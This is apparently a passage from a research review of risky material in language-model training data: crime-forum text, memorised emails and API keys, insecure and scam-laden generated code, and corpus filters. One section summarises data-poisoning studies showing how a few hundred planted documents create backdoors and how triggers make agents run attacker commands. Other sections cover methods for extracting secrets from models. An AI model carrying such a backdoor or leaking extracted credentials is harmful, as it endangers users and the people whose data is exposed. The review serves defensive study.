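Much of what people post on a criminal forum isn't about crime. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify the opening posts of about 121,000 threads on Nulled. A post counted as crime-related if it promoted, sold, requested or shared illegal goods or criminal knowledge. "Grey" posts were ambiguous, such as an offer to trade video-game accounts. The model labelled 25.6% of posts crime-related, 40.7% grey and 30.0% benign, and the rest were unclear. It matched the researchers' labels on 83 of 100 test posts.

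About 37.5% of the members who started threads posted openly about crime at least once. Fewer than a third began with a crime-related thread, and members who changed level usually moved one step at a time, for example from benign to grey. Crime-related threads drew an average of 58 comments, compared with 12 for benign ones. A few very long threads raise the crime-related average.

Members of this forum discussed crime as an ordinary subject. One member shared hacked accounts and offered more in return for reputation points. Another asked for help compiling a program for controlling other people's computers. XIN also has a busy arbitration section, a sign that its members expect fair dealing from one another. A model trained on these threads would learn from examples of people treating crime as a trade, in which they help beginners, build reputations and settle disputes.

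The grey posts may carry these norms too, and a content filter would have trouble detecting them. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest that some members stay vague in public to attract customers without attracting the police. Members who posted more grey threads were also more likely to send private messages, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The study covers only one forum from a decade ago, and someone who posts about a crime hasn't necessarily committed one.

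### Is dark-web text different from ordinary text?

*The Dark Side of the Language* (Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2022) compared drug pages and forum posts from the dark web with drug-related listings on eBay. The two sets had broadly similar word lengths, grammar and variety of vocabulary, differing mainly in how often pronouns and numbers appeared. Simple filters that check the form of a text but not its meaning might therefore miss criminal material.

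They then tested whether language models could tell legal from illegal dark-web text. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, BERT, a Google model from 2018, was right about 84% of the time on drug pages and 65% on forum posts, where guessing would score 50%. Simpler networks that used word meanings and grammar did about as well.

The researchers also pretrained BERT further on the dark-web text before fine-tuning it. When they used all the text, including the test pages but not their labels, accuracy rose to 90% on drug pages and 72% on forum posts. When they left out the test pages, accuracy stayed at 84% on drug pages and rose to 71% on forum posts. The gain on drug pages therefore seems to come from training on the test pages. The gain on forum posts could reflect vocabulary or writing habits that were rare in BERT's original training data, though the results varied by a few points between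 runs.

Each category had only 571 samples, all connected with drugs, and current models train on far more text than BERT did. Still, the similarity suggests that filters for spelling, symbols and sentence structure won't remove much dark-web text reposted on the open web. Some researchers have since deliberately trained models on such text.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody appears to have published a count of the underground forum pages in a general training corpus, or an estimate of how much of its security writing comes from offenders. The number of malicious files that ClamAV missed in The Stack is also unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to inspect a random sample of the files that passed. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten.

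Counting the forum pages would take much less work. FineWeb lists the address of every page, and Mahara filtered FineWeb-Edu by domain in only eight hours. Someone could repeat that filtering with the domains of CrimeBB's 36 forums in place of the security sites.

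## Do models repeat the secrets and personal data they were trained on?

A trained model can reproduce only a small part of its training data word for word. But a single exact copy of an email address or a working key can do harm, so researchers measure how often models produce such copies.

### What counts as memorisation

The usual measure of memorisation comes from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' 2022 paper *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A model has p-memorised a string s if s directly follows some passage of p tokens in the training data and the model, given that passage, outputs exactly s under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same result.

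To test for the password in the programmer's blog post, a researcher would give the model the 80 tokens that come before it and compare the continuation with the real password. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(s | prompt) = P(s₁ | prompt) × P(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × …

If a key has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, random sampling produces the whole key about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces it every time. But greedy decoding fails if a wrong token is the most probable at any step, while sampling might still occasionally get the key right. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a string is safe. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which describes experiments with made-up secrets, also warns that other prompts and decoding methods might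 succeed where one test fails.

Training adjusts the model to make the actual next token in each text more probable. Grammar and well-known facts follow patterns that hold across millions of documents, but a random key follows no pattern, so the model can predict it only by storing something specific to that key. One appearance usually changes the model too little for that. Each repetition adds to the change, so keys like the one that appeared 57,029 times in Common Crawl are at particular risk if they survive text extraction and the removal of duplicates. Programmers paste the same few software licences into a vast number of files, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that licences are by far the most frequently memorised kind of text in code models.

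The same paper reports that larger models memorise more. They have more parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, and so have more room for rare strings.

The text around a string also affects whether a model memorises it. The words "my password is" come before many different passwords, so they don't identify any one of them, but a line that names a particular service, web address and variable may come before only one key in the whole corpus. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives repetition and this kind of distinctive context as the reasons a model can memorise even a long random key.

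### Email addresses and phone numbers in Pythia

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) applied the test to Pythia, a family of research models whose corpus, The Pile, is public. They ran detection software over The Pile, checked a sample of the results by hand and kept 483 real items: email addresses, US and Canadian phone numbers, and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item.

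The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, repeated 13.6% of the items exactly. The smallest, with 160 million, repeated 2.7%. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Type of item | Items checked | Repeated by the 160M model | Repeated by the 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 5 | 42 |
| IP address | 127 | 6 | 18 |
| Phone number | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| Phone number with country code | 81 | 1 | 4 |

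Email addresses account for most of the difference between the models. Their rate rose from 2.3% to 19.6%, though it was already 19.6% in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The phone number counts are too small for us to judge much about the effect of model size.

Models also get parts of an item right. The 6.9B model produced the correct domain (the part after the @ sign) for 31% of the email addresses and the correct username for 26%. For phone numbers without a country code, it produced the right area code about 20% of the time but the whole number only 3% of the time. The area code is much easier to guess than the rest of the number because the text may mention the town.

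Subramani and colleagues estimate that The Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses. Multiplying that by 19.6% doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many the largest model can repeat (it would be about 2.5 million), because the sample may not have the same mix of text as The Pile. The researchers drew items from each of five categories (academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous) to cover a range of text.

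The way addresses are sampled can change the measured rate of repetition. Suppose 90% of a corpus's addresses are in old message archives, where a model repeats 5% of them, and the other 10% are in software manuals, where it repeats 40%. The model repeats 8.5% of all the addresses, but a sample with equal numbers from each source would give a rate of 22.5%.

The 12.6 million also probably includes many repeats of the same addresses, which a model is most likely to memorise. If a software project puts its contact address in thousands of files, the estimate of 2.5 million could count that address thousands of times. Even without these problems, a rate based on 214 addresses has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

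### How much does the prompt give away?

If a web page introduces Anna Berg of a company called Example and then prints the address anna.berg@example.com, a model could guess the address from the name and company without having trained on the page. The Pythia test still counts this as memorisation. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such guesses from real recall in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*

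They measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. Their cue score for a target string s and a prompt p is

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

where LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two share, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation, and |s| is the length of the target. For email addresses, they scored the username and domain separately, left out endings such as ".com", and took an average weighted by length. Anna Berg's address scores 1 because the prompt contains both parts. A phone number that shares no digits with the prompt scores 0.

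Luo and colleagues tested three models from the mGPT family, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. Their training corpus, mC4, is public, so the researchers could check which email addresses and phone numbers it contained. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model correctly completed 527 of about 49,000 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

The prompts revealed far more of the answer when the model got it right. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses that the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among prompts with scores below 0.5, the success rate was almost zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two. Half of them were French, because the French pages had many near-identical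 numbers.

The best evidence that the models were guessing comes from 16,826 further samples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same cue score, the models completed these about as often as the ones they had trained on. If they had relied mainly on memory, they should have done much better on the training data.

The researchers also prompted the models with a person's name, sometimes adding their phone number or email address, and asked for the missing detail. Across six wordings of the prompt, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most in a standard format based on the person's name.

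In another test, Luo and colleagues asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. About 0.3% of what the largest model produced was real, including 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. They call this negligible, partly because some of the email addresses were general ones, such as an organisation's "info" account. The phone numbers are harder to interpret. The prompts contained only a country code, so cues in the prompt can't explain the matches, but a model that writes hundreds of thousands of plausible numbers will match some real ones by chance.

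A few cases of apparent recall remain after controlling for cues. Of the largest model's 645 correct completions, at least three had a cue score below 0.5: a Belarusian email address with a score of 0, an English phone number with 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. Low scores are good evidence of memorisation, but the true number of memorised items could be higher, since the model may also have memorised some high-scoring items that it could have guessed.

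Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile. They used one of The Pile's sources, a public archive of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. GPT-J completed 333 addresses, or 0.95%. Subramani and colleagues found a rate about 20 times higher for email addresses in a Pythia model of similar size. The two groups prepared their prompts differently, but the gap is another reason not to apply either rate to the whole corpus.

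Nobody appears to have calculated cue scores for the 483 Pythia items. Some of the 42 email addresses that the largest model repeated were probably guesses, and the number could be anywhere from a few to nearly all. A correct guess still discloses the person's address, but removing the address from the corpus wouldn't prevent that, because the model could still construct it from the person's name using common address formats.

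### Keys and passwords in code models

A Google API key has a fixed opening followed by 35 characters. Each of these can take 64 values, which gives about 10⁶³ combinations, so a model that writes a real key that wasn't in its prompt must have memorised it.

Most of the keys that models write aren't real. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) describes a test in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, produced 2,702 plausible secrets. The researchers found 200 of them on GitHub. Only two worked, and both were example keys from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company. Copilot probably made up most of the others, though some may have been real keys that programmers had since deleted from their code.

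*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested five open code models, including StarCoder2 and Code Llama. It counted a secret as real if the service it was for accepted it, or if it appeared on GitHub as something other than a usage example. The paper's method recovered 1,076 real secrets, while two simpler methods recovered 845 and 230 from the same models, so such totals depend heavily on the extraction method.

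Recall also varied by type of key. In a preliminary test, the researchers extracted 100 real Google API keys, 100 Stripe test keys and 100 identifiers for Tencent's cloud service from StarCoder2, but no real Slack webhooks or Alibaba cloud identifiers. Their search of public code found 277 files with Tencent identifiers and 262 with Alibaba ones, so the number of files doesn't explain the difference between those two. The Tencent identifiers may have been repeated more often in the training data, but the study doesn't establish why the model recalled only one type.

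Many of these secrets would be of little use to a thief. Stripe's test keys can't move real money, and the cloud identifiers work only with a second, secret key. As with the live keys in Common Crawl, the number of secrets alone is a poor measure of the harm.

Few users try to extract secret keys, so *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) also measured how often models disclose sensitive data unintentionally. The paper tested two versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B on ordinary programming and mathematics tasks. Neither version disclosed a secret key. Email addresses and phone numbers from the training data appeared in at most 0.05% of single attempts. With ten attempts at each task, the older version disclosed something on 0.54% of tasks and the newer one on 0.1%.

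They then imitated an attacker who has part of a training file and wants the sensitive item in it. With ten attempts per prompt, the newer version produced the right item 2.41% of the time, 29% more often than the older version, even though the newer version's training data had 65% fewer pieces of code containing keys. The rate rose for both secret keys and phone numbers.

Rabin and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of keys in the data isn't enough to reduce disclosure. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. Each subgroup had at most a few dozen successes among thousands of attempts, and the two versions differed in other ways. The researchers also drew each version's prompts from its own training data, so the two were tested on different prompts.

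Commercial systems are harder to study because outsiders can't see inside them or search their training data. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported recovering credentials from three deployed systems.

None of these results gives the odds that a particular model will contain a particular leaked key. To control what a model trains on, some researchers plant secrets in fine-tuning data and try to recover them. Marinelli and Eckhoff recovered 37 of the 200 passwords they planted, but only after training a small model on the data 200 times to encourage memorisation. They also took the passwords from the most common ones in the RockYou list, so the model might have produced some of them anyway. *Unmasking the Secret Code* warns against using results from planted codes to estimate the absolute risk to real private records.

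### How one person's data affects another's

Whether a model repeats someone's email address also depends on which other people's addresses are in the data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted addresses from the Enron archive into encyclopedia articles and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the result. Each address appeared only once. They prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of unrelated web text and counted how many of the addresses appeared in its output.

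The researchers trained ten versions of the model, each on a larger share of the addresses. The version trained on half of them produced 57, and the version trained on all of them produced 283, about five times as many. The model also produced addresses from the first tenth over seven times as often once it had trained on all the others. These figures come from random sampling. Greedy decoding also produced more addresses as the data grew, but the increase was less steep.

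Some addresses didn't appear in the model's output soon after it trained on them, but did appear after it later trained on similar text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the addresses recovered. To test whether the similar text was the cause, they took 177 such addresses, deleted the later text that contained matching names and repeated that stage of training. The model then produced only 10 of the 177. A developer who tests a model for leaks and then fine-tunes it on new customer data can't assume the test result still holds.

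Removing data could also expose more addresses. The researchers deleted every address the model had produced, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the old one hadn't. They repeated the process until no more appeared, which took four rounds in total. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. Some change would be expected anyway because training is partly random, but five models retrained without any deletions exposed fewer new addresses.

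Borkar and colleagues think the newly exposed addresses had already been close to appearing. The original model gave them unusually high probabilities, and they appeared once the more probable addresses were removed. If this also happens in larger models, a company that honours one customer's deletion request could expose another customer's data.

Some of these addresses may also have been correct guesses. Enron's staff addresses follow a regular format, so a model trained on more of them will get better at inventing plausible ones, a few of which will belong to real people. That could explain part of the sevenfold rise, and it would fit the importance of matching names. Comparing these results with results for Enron addresses that were never in the training data would help separate guesses from memorized addresses. The experiments also used fine-tuning and fairly small models (some were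 repeated on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters), so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown.

### What works after exposure

Revoking a leaked key makes every copy useless, including any inside a model. The owner doesn't need to know which models trained on the key, and nobody has to retrain them. But the owner has to find out about the leak first, and revocation can't undo what an intruder has already done with the key.

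Most personal data can't be revoked. People can change an email address or a phone number with some trouble, but they can't cancel a home address, so the remedy has to involve the model. Retraining without the person's data is the most thorough option, but it is expensive for a large model and can have the side effects that Borkar and colleagues found.

Editing the finished model takes less computation, but it can damage the model. Marinelli and Eckhoff altered the part of their model most closely associated with the planted passwords, and could then recover none of the 37. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text fell from 40% to 10%, and further training raised it only to 19%. A gentler edit kept accuracy at 32% but left five passwords recoverable. They measured accuracy on only a handful of samples, and newer editing methods may do less damage.

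A developer can also block personal data, such as home addresses, in a model's output without changing the model. That helps when everyone uses the model through the developer's own service. But users can run an open model without the block, and a corrected version doesn't replace the copies they have already downloaded.

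## Do models pass on insecure habits and scam links from the web?

A model can habitually hardcode keys (write them directly into source code) without having memorised any. It may put "your key here" where the key should go. That placeholder leaks nothing, but a beginner who replaces it with a real key and publishes the program exposes the key. The usual safer method is to use an environment variable, a setting stored outside the code that the program reads when it runs.

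Masking every key in a corpus would stop a model from memorising the keys, but the model could still learn where programmers put them.

### Advice to hardcode keys

Truffle Security tested about ten popular models for *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys* (Leon, 2024) with two everyday requests, to post a message to a Slack channel and to charge $1 through Stripe. Most of the models hardcoded the key. Stripe's documentation did too, so a model that followed the official example would have made the same mistake. Slack's documentation used an environment variable, but Leon reports that the models still usually hardcoded the key. The newest and most advanced models did best.

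Leon also tried GPT-4o inside VS Code, a code editor. The model hardcoded the key in the chat window but used an environment variable, which is safer, in the editing window. VS Code detected the hardcoded key but still displayed the code, with a small note labeled "1 vulnerability".

Leon says the models "likely" learned to hardcode keys from insecure code in their training data. That is a reasonable inference, since hardcoded keys are common on GitHub and in Common Crawl, but Leon did not compare models trained with and without such code. The models could also have learned the habit from official documentation, where hardcoding keeps examples short, or from post-training, if graders preferred simple code. The test was small and its models are now two years old, so it is a poor guide to how often current models hardcode keys.

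### Known vulnerabilities in The Stack

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for insecure code in The Stack v2, the corpus that BigCode had scanned for malware. They used an archive that records the change history of nearly all public code projects. Programmers usually attach a short message to each change, and a message about a security fix may cite a CVE number, which identifies a known vulnerability in a public catalogue. The researchers counted a version of a file as vulnerable if the message for a later change to that file cited a CVE number.

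In the smallest and most thoroughly cleaned version of the corpus, 19,944 of about 87 million files had a later fix of this kind. The fixes cited 6,947 different vulnerabilities. Many had probably been public for years when BigCode released the corpus in 2024, since half of all the updates the researchers found dated from June 2020 or earlier.

About one file in 4,400 was vulnerable by this measure. The true share is probably higher because many security fixes don't cite a CVE number, though some counted files may be harmless ones that a programmer changed alongside the vulnerable ones. A broader search for words such as "fix" and "bug" suggests about 1.3 million of the files contain a mistake that someone later corrected.

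Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that these files affect what models write, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this. One file in 4,400 seems too few to explain much. A CVE number usually refers to a specific flaw in a specific product, whereas insecure habits are more likely to come from everyday shortcuts that appear in many files and never get a CVE number.

### How often do recent models write insecure code?

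Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on 119 programming tasks in five languages. Each task involved something with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive, but the request didn't mention security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task. The researchers tested whether each program worked, then ran it on input designed to exploit the likely flaw. Their main measure is

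gap = P(works) − P(works and is secure)

When given a single attempt at each task, the newest flagship models in the study wrote programs that worked but failed the security test between 13% of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% of the time (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini's programs worked 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working programs were insecure. These rates would probably be lower for programming in general, because the tasks were chosen for their security risks.

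Each company's newest model wrote working, secure code more often than its oldest tested model, but progress was uneven. The published results imply that OpenAI's gap fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 10% with GPT-5, then rose to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the flaws look like shared habits. In tasks that involved writing a user's message to a log, nearly all the working programs from every company's models left in the line breaks, which would let an attacker forge log entries. The models may have learned this from the same public code, although the request also gave them no reason to guard against attackers.

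A software library's design can also affect the result. In one group of tasks, which involved checking the signature on a login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The insecure programs accepted several signing methods instead of only one. Python's library can't read a token unless the programmer names the method, so nearly all the Python programs named it. Public Python code has to do this too, so the models probably trained on safer examples. But post-training that rewards models for writing code that runs would have the same effect.

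Copying bad examples can't easily explain every flaw. In one task, older models wrote code that used a plain text search. The newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a more powerful kind of pattern matching, which made their code less safe because an attacker can overload it with a carefully chosen pattern.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an earlier study that came closer to testing whether models repeat human mistakes. The researchers gave GitHub Copilot situations in which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the corrected version. It may have trained on that code or made the same mistakes independently.

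The review also covers tests on larger programs. In one, attacks succeeded against about half of the web applications that worked correctly. In another, most of the working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

Asking models for secure code helps, but it doesn't prevent all vulnerabilities. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of programs were still vulnerable when the researchers asked leading models to write securely and gave them security guidelines. The paper's method uses software to search for better standing instructions, which reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48% without making the programs less likely to work. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend showing the model secure library functions in the prompt, since models tend to use what the prompt contains.

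These flaws appear in ordinary programs and don't suggest that a model is malicious, unlike the broader bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Scam addresses in ordinary code

In November 2024, someone asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens on a popular trading platform. The platform had no official way for programs to place orders, but scammers had set up a fake service for this. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to the scammers. The code had errors, so the user fixed it with ChatGPT over several more rounds before running it. Within 30 minutes, the scammers had taken everything in the wallet, about $2,500.

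*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and tests whether it was a fluke. The researchers started with two public lists of scam sites and could load 28,570 of the pages. They had language models read the text of each page and write coding requests related to it. They gave the resulting requests, about 265,000 in all, to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, then extracted the web addresses from the code these models wrote. They counted an address as malicious if any of three security services flagged it.

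On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate varied from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. The rate would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to lead to particular scam pages, and some requests named the scam. All four models gave a malicious address in response to 3,150 of the requests, and 1,991 of those requests mentioned a known scam address or domain.

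The researchers turned 1,377 of those 3,150 requests into a harder test, after checking by hand that each was something a developer might plausibly ask. Three-quarters of the 1,377 don't mention a known scam address. The researchers then tried the requests on seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Gave a malicious address | Blocked by a content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% |
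| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models answered, its rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. All the rates are high because the researchers had kept only requests that led all four earlier models to give a malicious address. When they tried GPT-4o again two months later, it did so only half the time.

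General safety filters caught few of the malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in the code against lists of known scams before the user sees the code. They knew of no deployed model that did this.

### Did the models remember the addresses?

Chen and colleagues think the models learned the addresses from the web. Three companies trained the four original models separately, but all four produced addresses on the same 2,029 scam domains, nearly 60% of the average number of malicious domains per model. On this explanation, each company's training data included the same widely copied scam pages.

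The models wrote the code without searching the web, so live search can't explain the main results. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses were safe. Its rate of malicious addresses fell from 50% to 29%.

But live search might explain the $2,500 loss. The trading platform opened in January 2024, while Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. If the user's version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, the model probably didn't learn about the fake service in pretraining. The paper doesn't establish which model the user had or whether it searched the web.

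Guessing is harder to rule out. In the paper's worked example, the request names a scam brand, and none of the four models gave the address from the original scam list. Each combined the brand name with a common address format, and the result happened to be on a blocklist too. Grok's code for the same request included a comment that the address was an assumption.

Guessing could also explain why the models agreed with one another, since all four received the same requests. They agreed less often on complete addresses than on domains, and all four gave the same complete address in only 1,119 cases. This suggests that they often made up the rest of the address, though a scam service can also have several real addresses.

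A random guess would rarely match a known scam, so the model must have got the name from its training data or from the request. To find out which, researchers could measure how much of each address was already in the request, as Luo and colleagues did for email addresses. They could also test a model whose training corpus is public and search that corpus for the addresses the model produces. Shared web data is a plausible explanation for the scam addresses, but we don't yet know how many it accounts for. A guessed address is just as dangerous to the user, but removing scam pages from the corpus might not stop the model from producing it.

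### Text planted for models to learn

The scammers behind the $2,500 theft had posted instructions for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites for programmers. They may have been trying to fool only people, but such text can also end up in training data. Data poisoning means planting text to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

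*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much planted text it takes to create a backdoor in a model. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data.

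The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. To detect this, the researchers measured the perplexity of its output, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. For n tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. A rise of 50 already indicated noticeably worse text. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the data. This is probably because the trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text does little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

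Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The backdoor didn't make them leak data, write insecure code or help with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

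Planted text also has to get into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would do so. They simulated the process on saved pages and didn't post anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

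0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page would therefore succeed about 0.13% of the time. The real rate may be lower, since some comment sections require an account or have moderators. Text in advertisements almost never got through, because it usually isn't in the part of the page that crawlers save.

Graf and colleagues also pretrained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. The models became more likely to favour that company, but clean post-training removed much of the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

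A harmful backdoor proved more durable in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted text in 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to insert, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger and did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

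At 0.1% of the data, this attack used about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, in a single training run, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. These results confirm that a harmful backdoor can survive post-training, but they don't show that a few hundred documents are enough to create one.

Model size also had opposite effects in the two 2026 studies, with larger models keeping less of the planted preference but more of the planted command. Post-training may explain the difference. It includes many ordinary questions and answers that could weaken a general preference, but it is unlikely to include the trigger, so it would do little to remove the command. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which could stop a harmful one even if nobody has found the trigger.

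## What do developers filter out, and how much do the filters miss?

Developers can deal with some of this material before training begins. They may drop a whole document or mask part of it, which means replacing a string such as an email address with a neutral marker. Two fractions describe how well a filter works:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of real cases the filter detects, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of real cases it misses. If a filter flags ten strings and eight are real phone numbers, its precision is 80%. If the text contained 16 phone numbers in total, the filter's recall is 50%.

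A web corpus starts out as hundreds of billions of pages, so developers run filters that need little compute on everything and usually save those that need more for small parts of the corpus.

### Site blocklists

A blocklist lists websites whose pages a developer discards without reading. Looking up an address takes almost no time. The Allen Institute spent about $11,300 on the first round of filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind *Olmo 3*. Checking the addresses of 252.6 billion pages took 1.68% of the processing time, or about $190 of that total, and removed 2.3 billion pages (0.9%).

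These lists mainly target pornography and spam. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another data pipeline, reports that a public list maintained by a French university removed 0.26% of the tokens in a sample from a 2025 crawl. The developers of RefinedWeb started from the same list and noticed that it wrongly included some blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports fewer than 100 such sites among 4.6 million entries, but each had thousands of pages, so they accounted for a significant share of the pages removed. The developers inspected only addresses with more than 4,000 matches, so mistakes with fewer matches probably remained.

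A blocklist can't remove the programmer's password without removing the whole blogging platform. It also misses scam sites that are too new to be on the list, and criminal text on respectable sites. The scammers behind the $2,500 theft posted their instructions on GitHub and Stack Exchange, and few developers would block those sites for that reason.

### Patterns for email addresses and phone numbers

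A regular expression is a pattern that matches text of a particular form. One for email addresses might match some letters or digits, followed by an @ sign and a domain name with a dot in it. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used such patterns to mask email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes similar masking of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Neither set of patterns covers API keys, so a working Mailchimp key in the visible text of a page would pass through both.

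Patterns are fast enough to run on a whole corpus. Subramani and colleagues say that model-based tools, such as Microsoft's Presidio, do slightly better but are too slow at this scale. They ran their patterns on The Pile and checked 250 detections of each type by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Type of item | Detections | Estimated real items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
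| IP address | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone number | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone number with country code | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

Masking all 1,275,862 phone-number detections would hide about 278,000 real phone numbers and alter nearly a million harmless strings. The precision estimate has a margin of error of at least five percentage points, so the count of real phone numbers could be anywhere from about 210,000 to 340,000.

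The patterns for phone numbers produce many false matches because many other numbers are also ten digits long. For example, the largest whole number that many programs can store, 2147483647, begins with the area code for Dallas. Extra rules rejected nonexistent area codes, obvious placeholders, and numbers near words such as "ISBN", but most of the matches were still wrong. Almost none of the phone numbers detected by an older set of patterns were real. The Allen Institute used that older set on Dolma, the corpus for its first OLMo models, so many of the numbers masked there may not have been phone numbers.

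Email patterns are much more precise, but they flag so many strings that they produce about 3.8 million false alarms, almost four times as many as phone number patterns. All four types together produce about 8.3 million false alarms in a corpus of 383 billion tokens. If each is ten tokens long, masking them would alter about 0.02% of the text. That should hardly affect a general model, though the damage would be concentrated in places such as code and tables of numbers.

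Information without a regular format is harder to find. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports how well masking software performed on two much smaller datasets. The software found every email address with no false alarms, but its precision and recall for locations were only 52% to 62%. It masked every date that counted as personal data, but about seven of every eight dates and times it masked were not personal data.

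### Secret scanners

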